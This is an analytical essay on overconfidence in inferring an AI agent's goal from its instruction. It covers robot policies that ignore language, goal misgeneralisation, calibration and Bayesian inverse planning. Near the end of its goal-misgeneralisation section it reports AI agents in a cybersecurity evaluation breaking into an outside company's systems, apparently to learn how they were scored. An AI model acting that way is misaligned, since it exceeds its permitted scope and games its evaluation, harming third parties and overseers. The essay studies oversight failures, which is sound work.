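# Overconfidence in judging an AI agent's goal from the instruction it was given

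## Instructed agents, their goals, and what overconfidence means

Many robots and simulated characters now take instructions in ordinary language. Observers usually see both the instruction and what the agent does, so they can read the instruction as a description of the agent's goal. That reading may be right or wrong, and observers may be more certain of it than they should be. The problem falls partly within robotics, where engineers test whether agents use their instructions at all, and partly within psychology, where experimenters measure what observers infer from words and actions.

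A viewer watches a short film of a robot arm, captioned "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". The task comes from LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks on which developers of instruction-following robots commonly report scores. The arm moves to the bottle, grips it, lifts it and releases it over the basket. What can the viewer conclude about the robot's goal?

The film shows that the arm can carry out this movement in this scene. It would look the same whether the robot finds the dressing wherever it is placed, picks up whatever is on that spot, or repeats a movement memorised for this scene without tracking any object. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), a study of shortcuts in such robots, discusses another possibility, that the words may trigger a familiar movement without guiding the arm to the object.

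Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, changed the scene but kept the caption the same. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle altogether, the arm closed its gripper on the empty space where the bottle usually stood. The arm made nearly the same movement even when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) likewise reports high LIBERO scores with the language removed. Zhou and colleagues present their salad-dressing trials as qualitative observations, which show that a robot can behave this way but not how often it does. Still, a viewer who had seen only the original film could not have ruled out this behavior.

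### Policies, rewards and instructions

The learned part of such a robot is its policy, the mapping from what the robot observes to what it does. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the policy of a robot that takes instructions as

π(Aₜ | oₜ), with oₜ = [Iₜ, ℓₜ, qₜ]

Here Iₜ stands for the camera images at time t, ℓₜ for the instruction, and qₜ for the robot's sensing of its own state, such as its joint angles. Aₜ is a short run of future actions. The formula gives the probability of those actions given the images, the instruction and the robot's sensed state. A language-conditioned agent is any agent whose policy takes an instruction as one of its inputs.

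Robots of this type are usually called vision-language-action models, or VLAs. In *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025) define a VLA as a system that requires visual observations and natural-language instructions as inputs and directly generates control commands for a robot. They exclude systems in which a language model only chooses from a set of ready-made skills.

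These definitions specify the policy's inputs but do not require its actions to change when the instruction changes. *LangForce* (2026), a paper on training VLAs, distinguishes π(a | v, ℓ), a policy whose action a depends on both the visual input v and the instruction ℓ, from p(a | v), where the action depends on vision alone. A robot can receive ℓ at every step and still behave, in effect, according to p(a | v). *LangForce* calls this an "illusion of instruction following".

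Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the consequences of its actions, has another sense of "goal", based on reward. The agent receives a reward, a single number that is high when things have gone well and low when they have gone badly. Gureckis Lab's *intro to rl*, a university course text, describes the agent's goal as learning to act in ways that earn higher rewards. Notes on the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* state a much stronger claim, the "reward hypothesis", that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total reward.

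The robot in the film may never have received a reward, because a VLA ordinarily learns by imitation. A person steers a robot through the task, often many times, and training adjusts the policy until its actions match the recorded ones. Kadam and Parsa treat reinforcement learning from a robot's own attempts as a later stage of training that has only recently become practical at scale. For a robot without that stage, a measure of how closely it copies its demonstrators replaces the reward.

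### Three things called a goal

The instructed goal is the outcome that the instruction names. Zhou and colleagues define it precisely with a success test G(s, ℓ), which returns 1 if the state s of the simulated world satisfies the instruction ℓ and 0 otherwise. A policy's score is the probability that the test returns 1 at some moment before time runs out. The instruction is part of the test even if it has no influence on the policy, so a robot that ignores ℓ and always takes the dressing to the basket gets the maximum score whenever that happens to be the instruction.

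The training reward is the number the developers tried to maximise or, in imitation learning, how closely the policy matches the demonstrations. It describes how the policy came about.

The pursued goal is the outcome that the agent's behaviour consistently tends towards when instruction and circumstances vary. The word "pursued" need not imply an inner wish. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) call behaviour consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing the corresponding task well, whether or not the system represents the goal internally or desires it. They add that several goals may be consistent with the same behaviour in a given setting, which is the difficulty with the salad dressing.

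An experiment with a video game shows that an agent can learn to pursue a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. In the training levels the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to get there reliably. The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored the coin and still made its way competently to the end of the level.

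The CoinRun agent had no instruction, but the caption "get the coin" would have fitted a video of any successful training run. Anyone relying on that caption, or on the reward, would have wrongly predicted what the agent did in the new levels. They would have predicted it correctly from the description "runs to the right-hand end".

An agent may not be guided well by its reward even when it can see that reward. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. During training, it had a partner that already followed that order. When they then paired it with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed the partner and accumulated penalties, although it received its past reward directly as an observation.

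Only the goal a policy pursues predicts its behaviour in new situations. Training favours policies that do well in the situations it covers, where "fetch the dressing", "copy the demonstrations" and "repeat the usual movement" all lead to the same actions. Most films of successful robots come from such situations. LIBERO is an extreme case. Zhou and colleagues point out that its test tasks typically keep the instructions, objects, backgrounds and success criteria of training and shift only the starting positions slightly. When these goals call for different actions in a new situation, what the policy does need not match the instruction it was given or the reward it was trained on.

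The pursued goal predicts behaviour under change almost by definition, because it summarises that behaviour. This means that nobody can identify it from a single film, and a claim about it is supported only for the changes that someone has tried. Langosco and colleagues acknowledged that their agent might have been heading for a tall, left-facing wall rather than moving right, and they ran further experiments, which favoured "move right". In another of their tests, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. A viewer could not have known from the training films whether the agent would follow colour or shape.

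A policy may also pursue no real goal. When Shah and colleagues turned the sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. Langosco and colleagues' formal criterion for such cases is whether a stretch of behaviour is more probable if the policy is optimising some reward or if it is a "device", an unoptimised rule for turning inputs into actions. The arm that closes on air looks more like a device. Outside the scenes it was trained on, that robot may not be trying to do anything, a possibility that someone reading the caption may not consider.

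### Confidence, accuracy and the Brier score

A goal attribution is an observer's judgement that an agent is pursuing a particular outcome. It matters most when the observer is an overseer, someone whose judgement determines whether people trust, correct or deploy the agent. An overseer needs to be right about the goal, and also to know how likely the judgement is to be right, in order to decide whether to run another test before acting on it.

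Calibration is the agreement between how confident people are and how often they are right. An observer who judges a hundred films and gives each judgement a 0.8 probability of being correct is well calibrated if about eighty are correct. Overconfidence is confidence that exceeds accuracy. If only sixty of the judgements were correct, the observer would be overconfident by 0.2.

Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, assess goal judgements with the Brier score:

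Σᵢ (P(gᵢ) − 1[gᵢ = g_true])²

P(gᵢ) is the probability that the observer gives to candidate goal gᵢ. The term 1[gᵢ = g_true] equals 1 for the true goal and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. Ying and colleagues print the formula as a sum, but their results fit an average over the candidates. An even guess among their four goals scores 0.75 as a sum and 0.19 as an average, and they report 0.19 for a model with no information to use.

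Now suppose there are two candidates for each of ten films, "the dressing" and "something else". Two observers answer "the dressing" every time and are right about six films. One states a probability of 0.9 throughout, the other 0.6. Their average scores are

0.9 stated: 0.6 × (0.1)² + 0.4 × (0.9)² = 0.33
0.6 stated: 0.6 × (0.4)² + 0.4 × (0.6)² = 0.24

Both observers gave the same answers, so their scores differ only because they stated different levels of confidence. The more confident observer does worse than someone who states 0.5 every time, which scores 0.25.

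If an observer always states confidence p and is right with frequency a, the average Brier score is (p − a)² + a(1 − a), where lower is better. The first term is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, and the second depends only on accuracy. The observer therefore does best by stating p = a, which makes the score a sensible basis for payment, and Ying and colleagues paid their participants a bonus tied to a version of it. But because the gap is squared, stating 0.3 too little raises the score by the same amount as stating 0.3 too much. A poor Brier score is therefore not enough to show overconfidence; one also has to check whether p − a is positive.

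Overconfidence cannot be calculated this way from a rating such as "very confident", because there is no number to subtract the accuracy from. One person may use the phrase for anything above 0.7 and another only for near certainty, and a caption could change how people use the scale without changing what they would bet. Ratings can show that a group felt surer with a label than without it, but not whether the group was then too sure or had been too hesitant before and was now about right. A stated probability is also an imperfect measure of belief, but it can be compared with how often the person is right.

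Three claims about instruction labels are easy to confuse: that a label raises confidence, that it raises accuracy, and that it raises confidence more than accuracy. Suppose that without a label, observers report 55% confidence on average and are right 55% of the time. If a label raises both figures to 80%, the observers remain calibrated on average. If it raises confidence to 80% but leaves accuracy at 55%, they become overconfident by 25 percentage points. Only the third claim concerns overconfidence, and even a label that raises confidence more than accuracy could bring underconfident observers closer to calibration. Testing that claim requires an experiment that measures both confidence and accuracy, with and without the label.

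In a study by Ying and colleagues, participants watched a simulated human and robot cooperate to reach one of four gems, and half also saw the human's instruction to the robot. Before any movement, participants gave the true gem an average probability of 0.23 without the instruction and 0.51 with it, and the Brier score improved from 0.20 to 0.10. The instruction made people both more confident and more accurate, so this result is not evidence of overconfidence.

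In that experiment, the researchers chose the goal of each action sequence and wrote an instruction to go with it, so they knew the true goal and the instruction was reliable evidence of it. In films of a trained VLA, nobody has directly set the goal the robot pursues. An experimenter who treats the instruction as the correct answer will mark observers correct for repeating it, and will find that showing people the instruction makes them accurate even if the robot ignores it. Researchers must therefore vary the instruction and the scene to find out what the robot's behaviour depends on before they can measure overconfidence about its goal.

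## When the instruction does not describe what drives the agent

A robot can score highly on instructed tasks without using its instructions because of how people record the training data. An operator usually sets up a scene and performs one task in it many times. For example, a cabinet appears in recordings labelled "open the cabinet", and a bottle in recordings labelled "pick up the bottle". A policy that opens the cabinet whenever it sees it matches the recordings as well as a policy that follows the instruction, so training by imitation favours neither.

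*LangForce* expresses this as an inequality about the data:

I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction ℓ that remains after seeing the image v. I(ℓ; a | v) is how much the action a reveals about the instruction beyond what the image reveals. If every scene goes with a single instruction, H(ℓ | v) is zero, so I(ℓ; a | v) must be zero too. If ten tasks are equally common in one scene, H(ℓ | v) is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and a policy has to use the instruction to match the recordings.

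*LangForce* concludes that one-task scenes prevent a policy from learning to depend on language, which is a stronger claim than the inequality supports. The recordings contain no example of the cabinet scene with a different instruction, so they don't show what the policy will do when given one. It might open the cabinet anyway, attempt the new task, or stop working altogether. Only testing the finished policy can show which of these happens.

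There are two reasons to expect the image to affect the agent's actions more than the instruction does. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, point out that one recording can hold hundreds or thousands of image-action pairs but only one instruction, which stays the same while the images and actions change. The network also receives each image as hundreds of tokens, the units of its input, and these often outnumber the instruction's tokens by ten or a hundred to one.

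### Policies trained without language

*LangForce* compares an ordinary policy with one of the same design trained with every instruction masked. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark of household manipulation, the ordinary policy succeeded in 47.8% of trials and the policy trained without instructions in 44.6%. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison on LIBERO, where the policy succeeded in 96.2% of trials with instructions and 92.3% without them.

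Each comparison involves two separately trained policies, only one of which received instructions. Someone who saw only the scores could hardly tell which one it was, so a high score on these tasks is poor evidence of instruction following, as Gao and colleagues conclude. They also write that much of the mapping from image and instruction to action does not depend on the instruction. The masking experiment cannot support that claim about the policy trained with language, which could use its instructions and still reach the same score as the other policy.

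Their average also leaves something out. LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks, and Gao and colleagues averaged three. *LangForce* gives all four:

| LIBERO suite | Trained with language | Trained without language |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

The first three rows average 96.2% and 91.9%, almost exactly the figures Gao and colleagues report, which suggests that the suite they omitted was Goal. With Goal included, the averages are 96.5% and 71.4%.

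The tasks in the Goal suite share a scene. With bowls, a stove and a drawer in view, the right action may be to put a bowl in the drawer or on the stove. A policy that always performed the same one of the ten tasks would score 10%, which is about what the policy without language scored. The image evidently does not show which task is required, so the ordinary policy could not have reached 97.4% without using its instructions. This experiment is the best evidence that some tests require little use of language, but it also shows that ordinary training can produce a policy that uses it.

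Another *LangForce* experiment used recordings of real robots in varied surroundings. The policy without language fitted these recordings with an error of 0.13, against 0.08 for the ordinary policy. *LangForce* calls the errors comparable, though the first is more than 50% larger. In SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks different from the recordings, the policy without language succeeded in almost no trials, while an ordinary policy of the same design had a 55.2% success rate. *LangForce* treats this failure as a sign that visual shortcuts fail in unfamiliar surroundings, but it is equally a sign that the ordinary policy had gained something from language.

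### Removing the instruction from a trained policy

To learn whether a trained policy depends on its instruction, researchers have to change the instruction and keep the policy the same. Zhou and colleagues did this when they tried meaningless strings as instructions, but they gave no counts.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, supply counts for five VLAs. They gave each policy either its normal instruction or an empty one and recorded how often it completed the task:

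| Policy | Object suite, normal | Object suite, empty | Goal suite, normal | Goal suite, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96% | 98% | 12% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% | 70% | 97% | 0% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60% | 94% | 10% |
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% | 0% | – | – |

OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed an instruction in the Object suite, but SmolVLA, the smallest of the five, failed in all 500 episodes without one. The tasks can be done without language, since the *LangForce* policy without language scored 99.6% on the same suite. Someone who inferred from the masking experiments that VLAs ignore language in such scenes would be wrong about SmolVLA.

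The 500 episodes consist of 50 repetitions of each task from one fixed starting layout, so they are less varied than one might expect. In a smaller test, SmolVLA succeeded in 11 of 12 episodes with the true instruction and in none of 12 with an empty, one-token or irrelevant prompt. It clearly needed something like the instruction it was trained with, but it is less clear whether it used the instruction's meaning, because an unfamiliar input can disrupt a network that never understood the familiar one. Giving it the instruction for another task in the same scene would test this more directly, and overseers can run that test themselves.

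By contrast, a second version of SmolVLA, trained for the MetaWorld benchmark, did almost as well without instructions. Its success rate on easy tasks fell only from 85% to 82% when the prompt was empty. How much a policy relies on language therefore varies with its training and the scene, so a result for one version of a model may not hold for another.

Grant and colleagues conclude that VLAs use language mainly when the scene leaves the task open. The table supports this, since an empty prompt lowered success far more in the Goal suite wherever they tested both suites. On MetaWorld, they report that SmolVLA's success rate with an empty prompt was 82% on easy tasks and 41% on hard, visually ambiguous ones. But SmolVLA also did worse on the hard tasks with instructions, at 62%. With an empty prompt, it kept about 96% of its success with instructions on the easy tasks and 66% on the hard ones,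 a smaller difference in the same direction.

Grant and colleagues also changed what the instruction meant. π0.5 did a task in 29 of 30 episodes when told not to do it, compared with 26 of 30 when given the normal instruction. Changing the object's name made no statistically reliable difference to where the arm ended up, in 220 episodes of the Object suite and 180 of the Goal suite. They infer that π0.5 needs an object name to get started, but that the name does not determine where it goes.

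That is hard to reconcile with π0.5's 92.6% in the Goal suite, where the policy must use something in the sentence to select the destination. The policy may use a familiar sentence as a code for a task it has practised, and the rest of the sentence may be enough to identify the task when one noun changes. Such a policy depends heavily on its instruction but does not understand it as a person would. A caption would predict its behaviour well for sentences from training and badly for new ones.

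Lin and colleagues instead kept the instruction the same and changed the image. They trained a small VLA on short movements, such as lowering an object or carrying it to the left, then checked whether the predicted movement went in the instructed direction. It did in 98 of 100 cases with the image that normally accompanied the instruction, and in 63 with the image masked, where guessing would give 50. With an image from a movement in the opposite direction, it did in only 35, so the VLA followed the image more often than the instruction.

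The masked image is a weak test because a policy that has always had images may fail without one. The conflicting image is better evidence because it was an ordinary picture of the kind the policy had trained on. But in normal use the instruction and the image agreed, so a viewer would have seen the robot obey 98% of the time.

### Information the network holds and information it uses

A policy's behaviour may barely change with the prompt even though the prompt leaves a clear trace in the network's internal activations. Researchers look for such traces with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on those activations. Grant and colleagues used a probe to identify which kind of prompt π0.5 had received, for example a correct, empty or negated one, and it was right 99.3% of the time.

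The probe's accuracy shows that information about the prompt has reached the late layers of the network. Finding out whether the policy acts on that information would require a different experiment, because the probe is separate from the policy and can pick out any consistent difference in the activations, including one that does not affect the agent's movement.

Grant and colleagues say that probes classified the prompt with over 99% accuracy in every model they tested, but their detailed results report prompt classification only for π0.5. For OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T, they report 97.7% to 100% accuracy in identifying the task. This is weaker evidence about language, because when each scene has its own task, a probe could recognise the task from traces of the image.

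To find out whether a policy uses the information, researchers have to alter it and see whether the policy's behavior changes. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, in scenes that offered several possible goals. π0.5 then completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 episodes, compared with 139 under the true instruction. They then kept the filler but added a single fixed pattern to an early layer. They had calculated this pattern by comparing activations under the true instruction with activations under the filler. Success rose to 113 of 150. π0.5 succeeded in only 6 episodes with a random pattern of the same strength, and in 2 with a pattern from another task.

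Similar edits restored the goal in four of the five models, but not in OpenVLA-OFT. So in most of these policies, an instruction does produce a signal that selects the goal. The edits could restore only tasks the policy could already do in that scene, and the researchers did not test the edits against a competing instruction.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, measured how sensitive policies are to different changes in wording. They took 10,000 moments from LIBERO recordings and altered the instructions by substituting synonyms or more general words, reversing directions such as "left" and "right", naming objects absent from the scene, or deleting the text. They ran each policy on the original and the altered instruction, then ran it again on the altered one while restoring the activations from the original run at a single layer. This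 procedure, called activation patching, shows how much that layer's response to the wording affects the predicted movement. They also used attribution patching, which estimates the same quantity with less computation.

In the October 2026 study, both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 reacted strongly to empty instructions and especially to reversed directions. Naming an absent object had little effect, and in GR00T about as little as substituting a synonym did. The strong reactions count against the claim that these policies run on vision alone. The study is less informative about whether they respond correctly, because it scored every prediction against the original demonstration. When "left" becomes "right", a policy that understood the change would depart from that demonstration, and so would a policy that was confused by it.

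The result is also firmer for GR00T, where the two methods agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.95. For π0.5 the correlation was 0.09, and on reversed directions activation patching found a negative effect where the other method predicted a large positive one.

Wulff and Cangelosi think their findings are compatible with those of Grant and colleagues, because a change of wording can alter the predicted movement without affecting whether the task succeeds. That is plausible, since many slightly different movements will put a bottle in a basket. But Wulff and Cangelosi did not let the robot act on the altered instructions, so this explanation remains untested.

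### Instructions about how to act

Instructions may also specify how to perform an action, as in "grasp the carrot by its green end". In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) call these how-level instructions and call those that name the task what-level instructions. They tested five VLAs, two of which, including the LangForce policy, were built specifically to follow instructions better.

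The researchers collected failed attempts and had a vision-language model watch each one and write a correction of a sentence or two. They then reran each attempt from the same starting position in three ways: with the correction, with the opposite advice, or with no correction but a different random seed, which varies the movement by chance. If the policies used the advice, the correction should have helped most and the opposite advice least.

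| Policies | Failed attempts | Plain retry | Correction | Inverted correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three general VLAs | 390 | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Two built to follow instructions | 294 | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |

The percentages are the share of failures that succeeded on the rerun. Plain retries did best, but the comparison is uneven because the corrected attempts kept the random seed that had already led to failure. The comparison between correction and inversion is fairer, and no model showed a clear difference. Park and colleagues checked 50 corrections by hand and found that 44 matched the actual failure, so there were too few bad corrections to explain why corrections did no better than inverted advice.

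When a second model gave the robot a new sub-instruction at every monitoring step, the success rate fell by about 13 percentage points for the general VLAs and 17 for the other two.

Park and colleagues suspected the training data because each recording came with only one sentence, which could do no more than identify the task. They kept the recordings and added descriptions of each segment, such as which way the gripper moves. They then compared the robot's path under a correction with its path when the correction was inverted. The paths differed in the instructed direction in about 84% of episodes, against about 53% for policies trained equally long on the original sentences, with 50% expected by chance. Only the training text differed between the policies, so this is good evidence that the data were part of the problem. Task success did not consistently improve.

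They then built a benchmark, SIMPLER-IN, in which the image does not show how the robot must do the task. One task puts an invisible barrier on one side of a carrot and tells the robot to approach from the other side. The retrained policies sometimes reached the carrot, but they passed over the barrier every time they did. When the instruction said which end of the carrot to grasp or which part of a towel to place a spoon on, the retrained policies complied in 35% and 44% of their successes, respectively, compared with the roughly 50% expected if they ignored the condition.

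The barrier is an extreme case because real transparent objects are usually partly visible, but the grasping and placing tasks are fairly ordinary. The added descriptions rarely mentioned parts of objects, and the policies learned to respond to directions of movement and little else. If a viewer saw one of the successful grasps with the caption "by the green end", the grasp would often appear to match the caption, even though the words had not caused the match.

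### Goal misgeneralisation, then and since

Researchers knew of this kind of error before robots of this type were common. They call it goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its developers did not intend. The standard example is the CoinRun agent of Langosco and colleagues. The coin was at the end of the level throughout its training, just as the instruction "open the cabinet" accompanies the sight of the cabinet in robot recordings.

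Later work on VLAs has found the same confusion between an object and its usual place. Zhou and colleagues moved objects away from their training positions without changing the instruction. Two policies, OpenVLA and π0, failed completely once the displacement exceeded 0.2 simulator units, and the stronger π0.5 failed beyond about 0.4. The instruction still described the task correctly, but "goes to where the object used to be" predicted the policies' behavior better than the instruction did.

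Grant and colleagues looked for the cause inside the policy. They recorded activations from the part of π0.5 that generates movement while it carried out one task, then played them back while it was processing a different scene and instruction. The arm's movement followed the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. In tests on a real arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording before playing the activations back. In all 50 trials the arm went to the old position, where it picked up the wrong block if one was there and otherwise closed its gripper on empty space.

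They conclude that the policy stores movements tied to fixed coordinates. The evidence is good for the activations, which evidently encode a place more than "the object, wherever it is", but weaker for normal behaviour. The recording was made when the object was in its old position, so playback could be expected to reproduce that position. Without playback, the same arm went to the object's new location. Responses also varied across models, and the comparable figures for SmolVLA and GR00T were 52.1% and 57.0%.

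Adding more demonstrations of the same kind may not help. When Grant and colleagues cut the training data to a tenth, playback controlled the arm just as strongly. They expect more varied demonstrations to weaken the effect.

Language-model agents have since shown another way that an assigned task can mislead observers. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation was scored. Words can influence these agents, and their assignment accurately recorded what OpenAI had asked for, but someone who knew only the assignment would not have expected an attack on an outside company.

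## How an observer combines an instruction with observed behaviour

Cognitive scientists often model goal attribution as Bayesian inverse planning. Planning starts from a goal and produces actions. An inverse planner works backwards from the actions, asking how probable they would be under each goal the agent might have. Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, trace the approach to work by Baker and colleagues from 2009. Ying and colleagues extended it to cases in which the observer also sees an instruction:

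P(g | u, a₁ … aₜ) ∝ P(g) × P(u | g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × P(aₜ | sₜ, g)

Here g is a candidate goal, u is the instruction, and a₁ to aₜ are the actions, each taken in a situation s. The left-hand side is the probability of the goal given this evidence. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer calculates the right-hand side for every candidate goal, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

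P(g) is the prior, the probability that g is the goal before any evidence. In Ying and colleagues' mazes, a robot helps a human by fetching keys and unlocking doors. The goal is one of four gems, and none is more likely than the others at the start, so each has a prior of 0.25.

P(u | g) is the probability that the human would give this instruction if g were the goal. In one maze, the human asks the robot to unlock the blue door. The human can reach the green gem without help, and the red gem is closer to a red door, so the request would be odd if either were the goal. That leaves the yellow and blue gems, each with a probability of about 0.5. Ying and colleagues' program calculates this term by finding the most efficient plan for each gem and picking out the steps the robot must perform. It then uses GPT-3, an early large language model, to estimate how likely a speaker would be to request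 those steps using this instruction.

The remaining terms give the probability of each action under the goal. The model assumes that agents are noisily rational, meaning that they usually take efficient actions but sometimes take wasteful ones:

P(a | s, g) = exp(Q(a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(a′)/T)

Q(a) is the negative of the lowest possible cost of reaching g when starting with action a, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. T sets how noisy the agent's choices are. If an agent has two options and one costs one unit less, it takes the better option 73% of the time with T = 1, 52% of the time with T = 16, and practically always with T = 1/16. Ying and colleagues tried this whole range and got the best overall match with human judgements at T = 1, so people apparently allow for some wasted movement.

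Random noise is a crude account of error, however. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models agents that plan only a few steps ahead and so may have to double back. In a pilot with eight people, this model's inferences correlated with human judgements at 0.89, against 0.51 for a model with noisy actions. The sample is tiny, but the distinction matters for instructed robots, because an observer who can put every mistake down to poor planning or clumsiness never has to count a mistake as evidence about the goal.

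### What a truthful instruction is worth

Ying and colleagues tested their model on 120 people, 60 with the instruction and 60 without. The researchers made 20 animations from six mazes, and each participant watched ten. The animations paused at four or five points, the first before any movement, and participants selected every gem they thought likely to be the goal. The table gives the average probability on the true gem for participants and for the model.

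| | First judgement | Middle judgement | Last judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the instruction | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| People without it | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Model with the instruction | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Model without it | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

The instruction raised accuracy by 28 percentage points at the start, 12 in the middle and 2 at the end. People who saw it reached the right answer sooner, but by the end nearly everyone who hadn't seen it had inferred the same answer from the agent's actions. This result depended on the mazes, in which an agent heading for one gem eventually has to do something that would make no sense if it were heading for another.

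The model's judgements correlated closely with people's, at 0.965 when both the model and the people had the instruction and 0.925 when neither did. When people had seen the instruction but the model ignored it, the correlation fell to 0.87. People evidently combined the instruction and the observed behaviour in roughly the way the formula describes.

The researchers derived the probabilities from the gems participants selected; participants did not state them directly. If someone selected two gems, the researchers assigned 0.5 to each, so a person who leaned 70 to 30 towards one of them had no way to express it. The figures are adequate for comparing the two groups but are a poor measure of how sure any individual felt.

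The instruction also reduced disagreement among participants, lowering the standard deviation of their judgements from 0.188 to 0.150. They converged on the truth because every instruction was true. Ying and colleagues never paired an animation with an instruction from a different plan, so their study measures only the value of a true instruction. A false instruction might well make observers agree too, which is a reason not to treat the judgements of people who saw the same instruction as independent.

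### A policy that does not use its instruction

The model treats the human and the robot as a single agent with a shared goal. Both the instruction and the robot's actions come from that goal, which is why the instruction is evidence about what the robot will do. With a trained VLA, the instruction comes from an operator and the actions come from a policy that may or may not use it. An observer has to allow for both possibilities. If r is the probability that the policy uses its instruction ℓ, then before any behaviour

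P(g | ℓ) = r × P(g | ℓ, policy uses ℓ) + (1 − r) × P(g | scene alone)

Ying and colleagues' model in effect sets r to 1. For a VLA, the observer has to learn r from behaviour.

Successes can be a slow way to tell which policy is being observed. In RoboCasa, the policy trained with language succeeded 47.8% of the time and the one trained without it 44.6%. Suppose an observer is watching one of these policies and initially gives each a probability of 50%. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of the policy trained with language by 0.478/0.446, or 1.07, so ten successes in a row only double the odds, from 1:1 to 2:1.

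Now suppose someone changes the instruction to ask for a different task that the same scene allows. A policy that ignores language would do the new task only by luck, assumed here for illustration to be 5% of the time. If a policy that uses language still succeeds 47.8% of the time, a single success multiplies the odds that the observed policy uses language by 9.6.

| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the policy uses language |
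|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% |
| One success, usual instruction | 1.07 | 52% |
| Ten successes in a row, usual instruction | 2.0 | 67% |
| One success, swapped instruction | 9.6 | about 90% |
| One failure, swapped instruction | 0.55 | 35% |

Real robots also fail, and an observer learns just as little from failures with the usual instruction. If the policy does use language, the observer would need an average of roughly a thousand trials with the usual instruction to go from 50% to 90% confidence that it does, but only about three with swapped instructions.

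The result for the swapped instruction depends on the assumed 5%. At 20%, one success would raise the probability only to about 70%. The closest measured counterpart is LIBERO's Goal suite, where success rates were 97.4% with language and 9.8% without it. One success there multiplies the odds by 9.9, close to the figure in the example. The calculation also assumes that a language-using policy does the new task as readily as the old one. A policy that recognises only familiar sentences may fail when the instruction is swapped, even though it depends on language.

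Behaviour is diagnostic when it is much more probable under one candidate goal than under the others. *LangForce* uses the same comparison in training, rewarding a policy for actions that are more probable given the image and instruction than given the image alone. Whether behaviour is diagnostic depends on which goals the observer is comparing, much more than on how skilful the behaviour is. A flawless grasp of the salad dressing is strong evidence that the arm is not moving at random, but hardly any evidence that it is following the caption.

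Chandra and colleagues give an example in which even perfect behaviour reveals little about an agent's goal. They simulated a robot whose goal was to help another character, an animated cube of cheese, reach a coloured tile. The cheese got there by itself, so the robot's best course was to leave it alone, as an indifferent robot would have done. The researchers then had a program search for animations from which an inverse planner would infer that the robot was helpful. The program produced one in which the robot pushes the cheese to its tile and steps back. In one of their studies, viewers were nine times more likely to identify the relationship between the characters from animations made this way.

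Chandra and colleagues also used this technique to mislead viewers, in an animation where the robot seems to be helping until halfway through, when it turns out to have been hindering all along. A developer who picks the clip for a demonstration can have some of the same influence on viewers, even without meaning to deceive anyone.

### Where overconfidence enters

An observer who gives the language-blind policy a probability of zero will never detect it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the evidence and the result stays at zero. An observer who starts at 1% would think that policy more likely than not after eight failures in a row with swapped instructions. The observer who starts at zero would conclude from the same failures that the robot was trying to follow the new instructions but was bad at it.

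Few people would give a policy that ignores its instruction a probability of zero if asked about it. They are more likely never to have thought of one, which has the same effect. An observer who hasn't considered the correct hypothesis often still becomes confident in another. *Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex* compared several models of brain wiring after removing the one that had generated the data, and most of the probability went to one or two of the remaining models. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident*, report similar behaviour in the statistics of evolutionary trees, where Bayesian model selection can strongly favour one of several models that are about equally wrong.

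This happens because Bayesian comparison is relative. For example, a robot with a 47.8% success rate would produce the ten successes in a row about once in 1,600 runs of ten attempts, and one with a 44.6% rate about once in 3,200. The 2:1 ratio is correct, but an observer who saw such a run should suspect that neither rate fits. Both are averages over 24 tasks, and the robot may be very good at this one.

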